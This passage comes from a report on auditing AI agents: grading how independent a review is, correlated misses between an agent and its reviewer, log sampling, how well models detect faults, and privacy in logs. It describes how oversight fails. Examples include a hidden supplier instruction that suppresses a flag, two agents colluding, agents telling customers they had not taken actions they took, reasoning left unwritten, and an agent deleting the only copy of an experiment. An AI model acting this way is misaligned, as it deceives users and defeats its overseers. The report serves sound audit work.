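The evidence scale measures integrity, not completeness. Ghanem and Al-Bander handle completeness separately by requiring each important record to indicate whether the recording finished, what it covers and what it leaves out. It is less clear how they would grade an unsigned log that comes from an outside mail company and that the operator could not alter.

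The same scales apply when an agent reviews people's work. If a model checks invoices drafted by another copy of itself, its components grade is 0. At any grade, Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI systems gather evidence and suggest problems, but would require the opinion to be signed by a named person with the authority to withhold it.

### The weakest-link rule

A review's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. For example, if a regulator appoints a reviewer (control 3) who uses the agent's own model (components 0) to read the agent's account of itself (evidence 0), the overall grade is 0. An average would give this review a 1, even though the agent could have made up the evidence.

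An operator needs only one weakness in the review to get a good report it doesn't deserve. A reviewer under the operator's control can sign any report, a reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent may miss what the agent missed, and altered records can support a false account.

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the rule with an imaginary agent that checks a company's purchases. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the record of delivered goods, and it flags any mismatch. Four things could go wrong:

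- an instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress a flag
- somebody submits an invoice twice, with altered payee details
- the operator edits the log of flags afterwards
- the agent and a reviewing agent secretly cooperate to suppress a finding

In configuration A, the agent writes a monthly statement about its own flags. All three grades are 0. Nobody would discover an edit to the log, because nothing connects the statement with what the agent did.

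In configuration B, the internal audit team uses a second agent to review the supplier's ordinary logs, with the same family of model and the same connections to the company's data as the first. The grades are 1 for control, 0 for components and 1 for evidence, so the overall grade is still 0. There is a real audit team this time, but the hidden instruction would probably work on its agent too, and the operator could still rewrite the log.

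In configuration C, an outside firm repeats the checks with another supplier's model and a program that matches the documents by fixed rules. The purchasing agent runs on attested hardware, signs its tool calls and commits them to a witnessed log. The grades are 2, 3 and 3, so the overall grade is 2. The matching program catches the duplicate invoice, and any edit to the log breaks a proof. The two agents no longer share a supplier or tools they could use to cooperate, although a hidden channel might remain. Better technology cannot raise this grade, because the operator still pays the firm.

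### How shared faults limit a second reviewer

The components scale is based on a model that engineers use for backup systems. A backup pump is a poor safeguard if the same flood can disable it and the main pump, so engineers estimate what share of failures have a common cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same idea to an agent and its reviewer.

Suppose the agent and the reviewer each miss 10 per cent of 10,000 faults, and 90 per cent of each one's misses have a common cause.

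1. The agent misses 1,000 faults.
2. For 900 of these, whatever deceived the agent also deceives the reviewer.
3. The agent missed the other 100 for reasons of its own. Among the 9,100 faults without a common cause, the reviewer also misses 100, or about 1.1 per cent. It therefore misses about one of the agent's 100 and catches 99.
4. The reviewer catches 99 of the 1,000 faults that the agent missed, or 9.9 per cent.

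If an internal team reports only 60 per cent of what its reviewing agent catches, it reports about 59 of the 1,000 faults. If only 46 per cent of the misses have a common cause, the reviewer catches about 509 of the 1,000.

| Components grade | Share of misses with a common cause | Share of the agent's misses that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 70% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 46% | 50.9% |
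| 3 | 5% | 85.9% |

The general formula uses the correlation between the two sets of misses, ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If the agent misses a fault with probability *a* and the reviewer with probability *b*, then

probability that both miss = *ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

When the agent and the reviewer each miss 10 per cent of faults, the probability that both miss the same fault is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If 90 per cent of misses have a common cause, ρ is about 0.89 and both miss 9.01 per cent of all faults. That is 90.1 per cent of the faults the agent missed, so the reviewer catches the other 9.9 per cent.

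Adding more reviewers that use the same model barely helps. In the example with 10,000 faults, one such reviewer leaves about 901 undetected, and a thousand would still leave 900. One reviewer at grade 2 would leave about 491.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from assumed values rather than measuring real audits. They chose the 90, 70 and 60 per cent themselves. The 46 per cent comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which nine language models from seven families made the same errors so often that they were equivalent to about two independent judges. Those models were scoring text, and nobody has shown that the figure applies to audits. The 5 per cent is the top of a range that an engineering standard gives for varied electronic equipment. With other plausible values, the 5.9 per cent result could be as low as 2.0 or as high as 15.7 per cent. That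 result also leaves out anything the human auditors find for themselves.

With the same values, the model gives these results for the purchasing agent:

| Review | Grades (control, components, evidence) | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Edited log | Secret cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the agent's own statement | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B: internal team, same model family | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
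| C: outside firm, different model, attested log | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed log | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different model, attested log | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Regulator's reviewer, different model, ordinary log | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

An operator that pays for an outside firm but lets it use the agent's own model gains very little protection against hidden instructions. Its internal team would be much better at finding them with a different model. This comparison is fairly robust, because the internal team would have to suppress about nine in ten of its findings before the outside firm did better on hidden instructions. The result for the regulator's reviewer also supports protecting logs, because even a fully independent reviewer with a different model can't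 detect an edit that leaves no sign in the log.

The figures at components grade 3 are the most doubtful. The matching program can detect the duplicate invoice but not a hidden instruction, so the 5 per cent figure depends on the assumption that using several suppliers' models removes almost all the shared misses. If the share stayed at 46 per cent for that fault, configuration C would report 45.8 per cent of hidden instructions instead of 77.3. That would still be far more than configuration B reports. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose measuring the shares by planting known faults in test agents and giving them to reviewers at each grade.

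### Problems with the grades

The weakest-link rule treats a 1 for control as equivalent to a 1 for evidence, but the grades are labels on separate scales, and nothing establishes that they are equivalent. Splitting one of the control grades in two would change the overall grade of some reviews, even though the reviews themselves had not changed.

In the model, a review with a higher overall grade can have a lower worst-case result. An internal team with a different model and an attested log has an overall grade of 1, yet it reports at least 51.6 per cent of every type of fault. A review with a 2 on all three scales, which Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest as the minimum for high-risk uses, reports only 45.8 per cent of three of the four types. They concede that the minimum grades are placeholders and that readers need all three numbers. A customer should therefore ask for all three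 grades and treat the overall grade as a warning about the weakest. This weakest-link rule is still better than an average. Across all 64 possible combinations of grades, it overstated the model's worst-case result in 27 per cent of cases, compared with 92 per cent for the average.

Reviewers can also fail together without sharing any component. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that were written separately from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because some inputs were hard for everyone. Similarly, a forged invoice good enough to deceive two different models may well deceive a human accountant, so changing the model or adding a person may help less than the grades suggest.

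Extra reviewers are more useful, however, if the shared misses come from hard cases rather than a shared component. Toeda, who repeated the calculations, pointed out that the figures for one agent and one reviewer fit either explanation. At the rate from Kohli's judges, an agent and two reviewers would all miss 4.65 per cent of faults if the cause is a shared component, but 3.20 per cent if some faults are harder than others. With eight reviewers, the figures are 4.64 and 0.94 per cent. Researchers would have to test groups of at least three to find out which explanation is closer to the truth.

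Independence also does not make a reviewer competent. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade for a badly designed audit amounts only to "well-attested irrelevance". Their model also does not count false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged every invoice would look perfect. People have to investigate every false alarm, and some of the models that Dai and colleagues tested raised many. An operator should ask how many planted faults a reviewer found in a trial and how many false alarms it raised.

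Competence can conflict with independence, because the people who understand the most advanced models best have often worked with the companies that build them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on AI safety. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few qualified reviewers. Disclosing the ties and adding a second reviewer from a different background would be more practical.

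Even a competent, independent reviewer cannot answer some questions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A reviewer cannot certify that the model behind the agent is safe in the way they can check whether a person approved each email in March.

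## Can reviewers examine enough of what agents do?

One person could check all 400 emails that the company's agent sent in March. But a reviewer who spends a minute on each log entry gets through only 480 in an eight-hour day, so an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would need 21 reviewers.

METR ran into this problem in the summer of 2026, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. To read them all on site, each investigator would have had to finish 72 a day. Instead, they gave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents", using about $400,000 in free credits.

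### How many actions a random sample needs

The simplest way to reduce reviewers' work is to have them read a random sample. Suppose a share *r* of the actions in a large log break a rule, and the reviewer reads *n* actions chosen at random.

1. The chance that a randomly chosen action follows the rule is 1 − *r*.
2. The chance that all *n* actions follow it is (1 − *r*)^*n*.
3. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

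If one action in 1,000 breaks the rule, a sample of 100 has a 9.5 per cent chance of including a breach. For a 95 per cent chance, the reviewer has to read 2,995 actions, which takes more than six working days at a minute each. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every breach. A reviewer who recognises only half of them has to read 5,990 actions for the same chance of finding one.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, made a similar calculation for flaws in tests of AI agents. They assumed that people notice 80 per cent of flaws and a language model notices 50 per cent. To conclude that no more than 5 per cent of transcripts contain a flaw, a person would have to read about 75 without finding one, and a model about 120.

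If reviewers find no problems in a random sample, they can estimate the most often that problems are likely to occur. For example, if a careful reviewer reads 299 randomly chosen emails and finds an approval for each one, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that people approved at least 99 per cent of its emails. To show that people approved every email, the reviewer would have to check them all.

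Reviewers often have to read a whole run to understand one action, which makes sampling less efficient if breaches come in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that mistakes do cluster. Software agents got 3.0 per cent of steps wrong after a correct step but 40.4 per cent after a wrong one. Suppose runs have 100 actions each and one action in 1,000 is a breach. If every breach is in a different run, one run in ten contains a breach, and reading 29 runs gives a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If breaches come in groups of ten within a run, only one run in 100 contains any, and the reviewer must read 299 runs for the same chance.

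### Choosing what to examine

Random sampling is one of four methods, and they suit different requirements.

| Method | Requirements it suits | Example for the email agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Limits on how often something goes wrong | At least 99 per cent of replies quote the right account balance | Usually misses rare breaches |
| Risk-based selection | Rules whose breach would be serious and has known warning signs | No customer list leaves the company | Misses breaches without those signs |
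| Fixed rules run over every entry | Rules that depend on recorded facts | Every external email has a matching approval | Cannot use facts that the log does not hold as data |
| Review by a language model | Rules that depend on meaning or on several facts together | No email identifies a customer to an outsider | Misses breaches and raises false alarms |

With risk-based selection, the reviewer reads the entries most likely to matter, such as large payments or emails with attachments. Suppose 10,000 actions include ten breaches, and eight of these are among the 500 emails with attachments sent outside the company. A reviewer who reads those 500 emails can find all eight. A reviewer who reads 500 actions chosen at random has about a 40 per cent chance of finding even one breach.

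Selective review works only if the reviewer knows what to look for. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then completed its task, so a reviewer who selected only failed runs would not have opened this one. Rahman and colleagues identified 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs, and a search for suspicious text patterns missed 77 per cent of these actions. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the entries they did not select. They should keep their selection criteria private, because an operator that knows the criteria can be careful only with the entries that meet them.

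Software can run fixed rules over the whole log, so nobody has to choose which parts to review. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme in which an agent's provider writes its promises as code and sets aside money to pay users if the agent breaks them. The provider might promise that the agent will email only people on a certain list, or will delete nothing without permission. The scheme excludes "subjective" rules, such as a ban on sending money to people the user dislikes.

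On three sets of test tasks, these rules detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one. Many of the missed violations depended on information that appeared only in conversation. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record users' permissions and security-relevant details as structured data, the detection rate rose to 79.8 per cent. For this kind of review, an operator can detect many more violations by improving the log, without changing the rules.

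### When most alarms are false

With the better records, the rules also flagged 7.4 per cent of the runs without a violation. How much this matters depends on how common violations are. The table applies the same two rates to 10,000 runs.

| Runs with a breach | Breaches flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 798 of 1,000 | 666 | 55% |
| 1 in 100 | 80 of 100 | 733 | 10% |
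| 1 in 1,000 | 8 of 10 | 739 | 1% |

When one run in 1,000 contains a breach, reviewers have to investigate 747 alarms to find eight breaches, which takes about 125 hours at ten minutes per alarm. The rules are still worth running, because 747 runs chosen at random would contain fewer than one breach on average. But reviewers may stop reading alarms carefully if 99 in 100 are false. For half of the alarms to be real, the rules would have to wrongly flag only about one clean run in 1,250.

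Reviewers can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more misses. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a model to search agents' records for cheating and repeatedly adjusted it to raise fewer false alarms. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases.

Misses are harder to measure than false alarms, since nobody investigates a run that raised no alarm. In the last row of the table, two breaches remain among 9,253 unflagged runs. A reviewer who spot-checks 500 of these runs has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of the breaches. The documentation for a log-analysis package, *Transect* (2026), similarly warns that a low rate of corrections in its checks on model-assigned labels does not establish a low rate of errors.

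High agreement with human reviewers can be misleading for the same reason. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a person checked 81 labels for whether an agent had genuinely verified its work, and answered no for 75 of them. A detector that always answered no would have agreed with the person 93 per cent of the time without identifying any genuine verification. The actual detector scored 0.29 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

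### How well language models find faults

Only a person or a language model can apply a rule that depends on meaning, and models read much faster. Researchers began systematically testing how well models do this in 2025. *TRAIL* (2025) introduced a set of agent records with marked errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) counts 841 errors in its 148 records. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) asked models to name the agent and the step responsible for a failure. It compared reading the whole log at once, judging it step by step, and repeatedly deciding which half contained the mistake.

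Rahman and colleagues tested six more recent models on runs in which people had marked the first mistake. These are the results for 600 software runs, of which about half had failed:

| Model | First mistake located exactly | Located within three steps | Failed runs flagged | Flagged runs that had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 70.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 82.0% | 60.9% |
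| Qwen 3.5 | 19.1% | 32.4% | 73.6% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 66.2% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 62.1% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 31.7% | 66.0% |

The best model located the exact mistake in about a quarter of the failed runs. On computer-use tasks the best result was 32.3 per cent, and on much shorter scientific tasks it was 63.2 per cent. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better. Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model on labelled runs, and it located mistakes better than the large general models.

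Deciding whether a run failed at all is easier, but the results in the last column would be far worse in an ordinary audit, where failures are rarer. GPT-5.5 found 82 per cent of the failures but also flagged about 55 per cent of the correct runs. At those rates, if ten runs in 10,000 had failed, it would find about eight of them and wrongly flag about 5,500 correct runs.

In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 72 methods of finding agent failures, including eleven language models. On 126 failed runs, the best score for naming the step responsible for the failure was 45.2 per cent. They point out that a weak method and a log with too little information can produce the same low score, so an operator should check the log before replacing the reviewer.

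Models may do better when they check one specific rule. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, compared three kinds of text that a small model could read before deciding whether a run had broken a written policy:

- **The full record** worked best for policies about what a message said, such as a ban on sharing someone's private information.
- **A list of tool calls extracted by a script** worked best for policies about a single action, as long as the log recorded the details of each call. It did no better than chance on one set of policies that combined several facts, partly because it left out the user's messages.
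- **A summary written by a model** worked best for one set of combined policies, mainly because of a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned.

For that set of combined policies, the researchers allowed at most one false alarm per ten clean runs. The small model then caught 60 per cent of violations from the summaries but only 6 per cent from the full records. A larger model caught 45 per cent from the full records. Reusing one summary to check a long run against eight policies took about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), including those used to write it, compared with 240,000 for rereading the full record each time. But any fact the summary omits is missing from every later check, so Nagarajan and colleagues advise keeping the full records.

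People are still needed when several models review the same material, because the models can all miss the same thing. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems searched company filings for a type of loan condition, and all four missed it in about one in eight of the filings that contained it. The experiment by Dai and colleagues showed that models can also miss altered records.

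Automated review can find problems for a person to confirm. Mohl and colleagues' scanners found real flaws in five widely used tests of AI agents, including some that random manual inspection would probably have missed. The scanners' accuracy varied greatly between tests and types of flaw, so a scanner that works well on one agent's logs may not work well on another's.

### What the agent's own words leave out

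Reviewers should compare what an agent wrote with what it did. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) examined agents that handled bank customers' requests, and found 287 conversations in which the agent broke a conduct rule. In 26.1 per cent of these, two AI judges agreed that the agent had taken an action and then told the customer it had not. A reviewer who read only the messages would have believed that the agent had not taken the action.

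Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and logs may include it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, found that newer models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down, which suggests that written reasoning is becoming a less complete account of why a model acted. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable. A reviewer should investigate if the reasoning mentions a plan to avoid the approval step, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the agent had no such plan.

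### When to review again

An annual review is poorly suited to an agent that changes every month. Suppose April's version breaks a rule in one action in 1,000 and the other versions never do. A reviewer who reads 2,995 actions spread evenly over the year reads about 250 from April and has only a 22 per cent chance of finding a breach. A reviewer who tests only the current version in December has no chance of finding one.

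Delay also lets breaches accumulate. At 10,000 actions a day, the same fault causes ten breaches daily. If it starts just after an annual review and nobody notices, the agent will commit about 3,650 breaches before the next one. Quarterly reviews, the schedule AIUC-1 uses for its technical tests, would reduce that to about 900. Fixed rules run every night could catch the fault after about ten breaches, if the log has the necessary fields.

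The best time for a person to review an agent's work is soon after a change to the system. AIUC's proposed triggers cover the model, tools, permissions and logging, but changes to the harness, the software around the model, matter too. *The Harness Is the Model* kept each model fixed and changed only the harness. This altered how well the agents followed banking rules, and the effect differed between models. An operator therefore can't assume that a new harness is safe because it worked well with another model.

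| Change | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|
| Model, instructions or harness | Repeat the tests and read a new sample of real actions |
| New tool or wider permissions | Add rules for the new actions and read the first uses in full |
| Logging | Check at once that the log still has the fields each rule needs |
| The standard or policy | Run the new rule over stored logs as well as new ones |
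| The model that reviews the logs | Measure its misses and false alarms again on known cases |

Some operators edit their agents' instructions several times a week, so fully reviewing every small edit would be wasteful. A reasonable minimum is to run the fixed rules continuously and have someone read the first 299 actions after each substantial change. If all 299 follow the rules, the reviewer can be fairly confident that the new version breaks them less than 1 per cent of the time on that kind of work. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could still commit almost 100 breaches daily, so an operator that cannot tolerate that many needs a larger sample or a control that blocks breaches before they happen.

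## How do logs and reviews support privacy, and how can they harm it?

The more of an agent's log a reviewer reads, the more the reviewer learns about the people in it. The company's email agent opens customers' records all day, and some of them contain medical details or bank account numbers. Permissions can limit which records the agent opens, but they can't show afterwards whether it needed a particular record or where the information went next. A log can help answer both questions, but only if it keeps information about those customers, sometimes long after the agent has finished with it.

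### Checking a privacy rule against a log

Suppose the company sells travel insurance. Under its policy, once the agent has read health data in a run, it must not email anyone outside the company unless a program has redacted the message first. This is the log of one run:

| Entry | Action | Category of data | Recipient | Redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads customer 14's address | Contact | – | – |
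| 2 | Emails a courier | Contact | External | No |
| 3 | Reads customer 27's medical claim | Health | – | – |
| 4 | Emails the claims team | Health | Internal | No |
| 5 | Emails a translation agency | Health | External | Yes |
| 6 | Emails a courier | Contact | External | No |

A simple program can check the rule by reading the log once. It accepts entry 2 because the agent had not yet read any health data. At entry 3, it records that the agent has now read some. It accepts entry 4 because the recipient is a colleague, and entry 5 because of the redaction. It then reports that entry 6 breaks the rule.

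The last email contained only an address, so it probably harmed nobody. The rule still forbids it because the rule depends on the order of events, not the message's contents. A narrower rule could ban only messages that draw on health data, but then the log would have to record where each message's contents came from. The company also has to decide when the ban ends. If it ends with the run, an agent that saves a customer's illness in its memory could mention the illness to an outsider the next day without breaking the rule.

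The program needs only the word "health", not the name of customer 27's illness. The redaction program, not the agent, should write the "yes" in entry 5. Even then, the entry is evidence only that the program ran, not that it removed every medical detail.

Someone also has to assign the categories. *AudAgent* (2025) describes a tool that automates this. The Presidio detector searches the record of an agent's run for personal data, and AudAgent labels each item with its type, the outside tools that received it and how long the agent held it. AudAgent then compares the labels with a privacy policy. In one example, an agent collects a user's email address and passes it to Gmail to send a welcome message, all within three seconds. If the policy did not allow the agent to share addresses with Gmail, the comparison would reveal the violation.

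AudAgent calculates how long the agent held the address from the times when the address appears in the record, so it can't determine how long Gmail keeps its copy. It also can't check anything the detector misses. For example, the detector might miss a pregnancy if a customer writes that she can't fly until the baby comes, because she hasn't used a medical term.

### Breaches and requests from customers

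After a breach, a log can narrow down who was affected. Suppose hidden instructions in an email make the agent send customers' records to a stranger. If the log lists the 212 records the agent opened during the attack, the company can warn those customers. Without the list, it might have to warn all 50,000 of its customers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company normally has 72 hours after discovering a breach to notify the regulator, and the notice should estimate the number of people affected if possible.

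The GDPR also lets people ask what data an organisation holds about them, why it uses the data and who has received it. From the log above, the company could tell customer 27 that the agent read the medical claim and sent a redacted message to a translation agency. It could explain why only if the log also identified the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build interfaces where users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf. Such interfaces would help the employee who gave the agent the task, but customer 27 does not use the agent and would still have to ask the company.

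People who run an agent on their own computer can keep its log themselves, which protects privacy better than a company's log because no company has to hold the record. *Right to History* (2026) argues that these people should be entitled to a complete, tamper-evident record of what the agent does on their computer.

To answer requests quickly, a company needs to be able to search its log by customer. But anyone else who gets into the log can use the same search to assemble a history of one customer's complaints, illnesses and payments.

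### Email warnings to hospital staff

Hospitals have more experience than most organisations in using logs to protect privacy, because many employees can open a patient's record but only a few have a reason to. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical centre. From January to July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened the record of a patient they were not treating, and the hospital later confirmed that every case was a breach.

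On the night of the breach, 219 of these employees received an email saying that the system had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that this violated the patient's privacy. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
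| Further breaches | 4 | 326 |

The warnings appear to have been extremely effective for something so cheap, but the report of the trial has problems. Jiang and colleagues call the trial "nonrandomized" in the title, but write that the warned employees were randomly selected. In describing their statistics, they refer to hospitals' Medicaid costs, which have nothing to do with the trial. One of the researchers worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patients' records. Still, the difference between 2 and 40 per cent is so large that a flaw in how the hospital chose the two groups would have to be severe to explain it.

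The trial provides less evidence about employees who browse many patients' records, because 313 of the 326 further breaches in the unwarned group involved the same patient as the employee's first breach. Most of these employees were apparently following one person, perhaps a relative or a colleague, and an email was enough to stop this kind of access.

To do this, the hospital needed a log of who had opened each file and a list of who was treating each patient. The log can easily become useless when an agent opens the files. If an employee asks the agent to look up a neighbour's claim and the log records only that the agent opened it, the company can't tell which employee to warn. The log therefore has to identify both the agent and the person who gave it the task.

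### What PwC checked at Facebook

A privacy review can look thorough and still miss serious misuse. In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years. Facebook hired PwC, one of the largest accounting firms.

Facebook (2013) sent the FTC the first assessment, which covered 180 days. Thirteen people from PwC had spent fifteen weeks at Facebook's headquarters, held more than 65 meetings and examined policies and samples of data. However, their task was to give an opinion on statements that Facebook's management had written about its own programme. One was that Facebook gave personal information to outside developers only for the purposes in its notices and with users' "implicit or explicit consent". PwC tested evidence that the company's controls supported these statements. It took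 no responsibility for whether Facebook complied with privacy laws or for how the company interpreted them. By 2015, the programme had nine such statements and 61 controls (Facebook, 2015).

The public version of the 2013 assessment omits the details of almost all the tests, so outsiders can't judge how well PwC checked the statement about developers. Gray (2018) argues in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* that this kind of review can be circular, because the assessor may certify a programme as reasonable on the basis of management's assertion that it is. Gray also quotes a security specialist who objects that companies seeking a similar certificate set the standard they have to meet.

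The 2013 assessment describes Facebook's monitoring as a way to detect misuse by developers, for example by finding apps without a working link to a privacy policy. The Department of Justice (2019) alleges in its complaint that a tool checked whether the link worked, but that Facebook did not check whether the policy met Facebook's rules. An assessor could test this control and find that it worked every time without learning what developers did with the data.

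PwC also depended on Facebook to disclose how it enforced its rules. The complaint alleges that how severely Facebook punished developers depended partly on how much money they brought in, and that Facebook did not tell PwC this. Facebook settled the case, so no court ruled on these allegations.

The best-known misuse of Facebook data involved Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data on millions of people through a personality quiz. Many of them had never taken the quiz, but their Facebook friends had. PwC nevertheless concluded in its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough. EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy, points out that PwC wrote this after Cambridge Analytica had taken the data of 87 million users. Facebook knew about the misuse during the assessment period, but the public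 version does not show whether Facebook told PwC.

PwC did notice a related weakness in 2013, when it found "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether phone makers followed its rules on user data. Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018) reports that the finding became public only five years later, through a letter to a US senator. When the FTC asked in 2015 how PwC had treated companies that Facebook had bought, PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it to the FTC.

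Facebook had evidence that would have been more useful to a reviewer than its management's statements. According to the complaint, the company examined a set of apps in September 2013 and found that one had made more than 450 million requests for data in 30 days, about 33 for each monthly user. But when Facebook began investigating misuse in 2018, it could not find out where most of the data had gone after developers took it, partly because it had no organised system for tracking it.

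The 2019 settlement imposed a $5 billion penalty and changed the assessor's job. According to the FTC (2019), the new order requires the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, without relying mainly on management's assertions. Facebook may not mislead the assessor. The FTC's fact sheet adds that the assessor meets a board committee without management present, and that only this committee and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor.

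This assessor found several gaps and weaknesses in the programme, which the FTC cited when it accused Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the new order. Meta went to court to stop the FTC from reopening the order, and the case was still going on in April 2026 (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt*, 2026). One company's experience can't prove that the new rules for the assessor made the difference, but reviewers who do their own tests are much better placed to find what management has overlooked or left out.

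### A log is a new store of personal data

A full log helps reviewers test an agent's conduct for themselves. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends recording an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. If the email agent reads one medical claim, this log could contain the diagnosis four times: in the file the agent opened, in its reasoning, in a rejected draft and in the email it sent. All four copies could remain after the company deletes the claim from its customer database.

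Such a log is useful to a thief because it brings together information from many systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls a complete log "a high-value target" and warns that it may also contain details from the digital tokens that give an agent its access. Protections against tampering add to the risk by making entries harder to delete. If an operator deletes one customer's entries from a hash-chained log, the chain breaks, and a reviewer may be unable to tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up.

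A court can also stop an operator from deleting its records on schedule. OpenAI normally erases deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that deleted conversations might show people using ChatGPT to read articles they had not paid for. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats* reports that the judge refused the publishers' first request in January 2025, but asked why OpenAI could not separate and anonymise the data of users who had asked it to delete their conversations.

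On 13 May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs. These included temporary chats, responses to other companies' software, and data that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted at a user's request or to meet a privacy obligation (LexBlog, *Too Big to Preserve?*, 2025). A second judge upheld the order on 26 June (Gülen, *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*, 2025).

The order did not affect every customer. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists exceptions for the business and education versions of ChatGPT. It also says that some companies connect their software to OpenAI's models under an agreement that OpenAI will store nothing, so OpenAI had none of their conversations to preserve.

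A new order on 9 October 2025 ended OpenAI's duty to keep future conversations. OpenAI still had to keep some of the data it had already saved, and Willison (2025) notes that it also had to keep data from accounts the newspaper had flagged. Later that month, OpenAI was still storing some conversations from April to September, though it no longer had to keep any from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A conversation that an American user deleted in May could therefore still have existed in October.

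An agent's log could become evidence in the same way, and it may reveal more than a chat because it includes the files the agent opened. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advice to businesses from the law firm Duane Morris, recommends building systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. A company that can do this is more likely to persuade a court to accept a narrower order. If it can only turn deletion on or off for everyone, a dispute about one customer could force it to keep everybody's data.

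### How long to keep the log

The GDPR lets an operator keep only the personal data that its purpose requires (data minimisation), and the operator must delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them for that purpose (storage limitation). Neither principle sets a fixed period, but logging rules often set a minimum, such as the AI Act's six months for high-risk systems.

An operator can usually meet both logging and privacy requirements by storing log entries separately from the contents of messages and files, and deleting the contents sooner. The entries record that the agent sent an email, to whom, in what category and with whose approval. A company with a yearly audit might keep entries for 13 months and message text for 60 days. It would have to justify both periods, because a minimum retention period in one law doesn't permit it to keep everything for that long, and the possibility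 that an auditor might someday want a customer's diagnosis is a weak reason to keep it.

With these retention periods, an auditor in December could not read an ordinary email from March to see whether it identified a customer. The company can reduce this loss by checking emails against rules about meaning before the 60 days end, and by keeping the text of any flagged email until someone resolves the case. The auditor should also read a random sample of unflagged emails every month or two, or the December audit will depend on the company's own checks.

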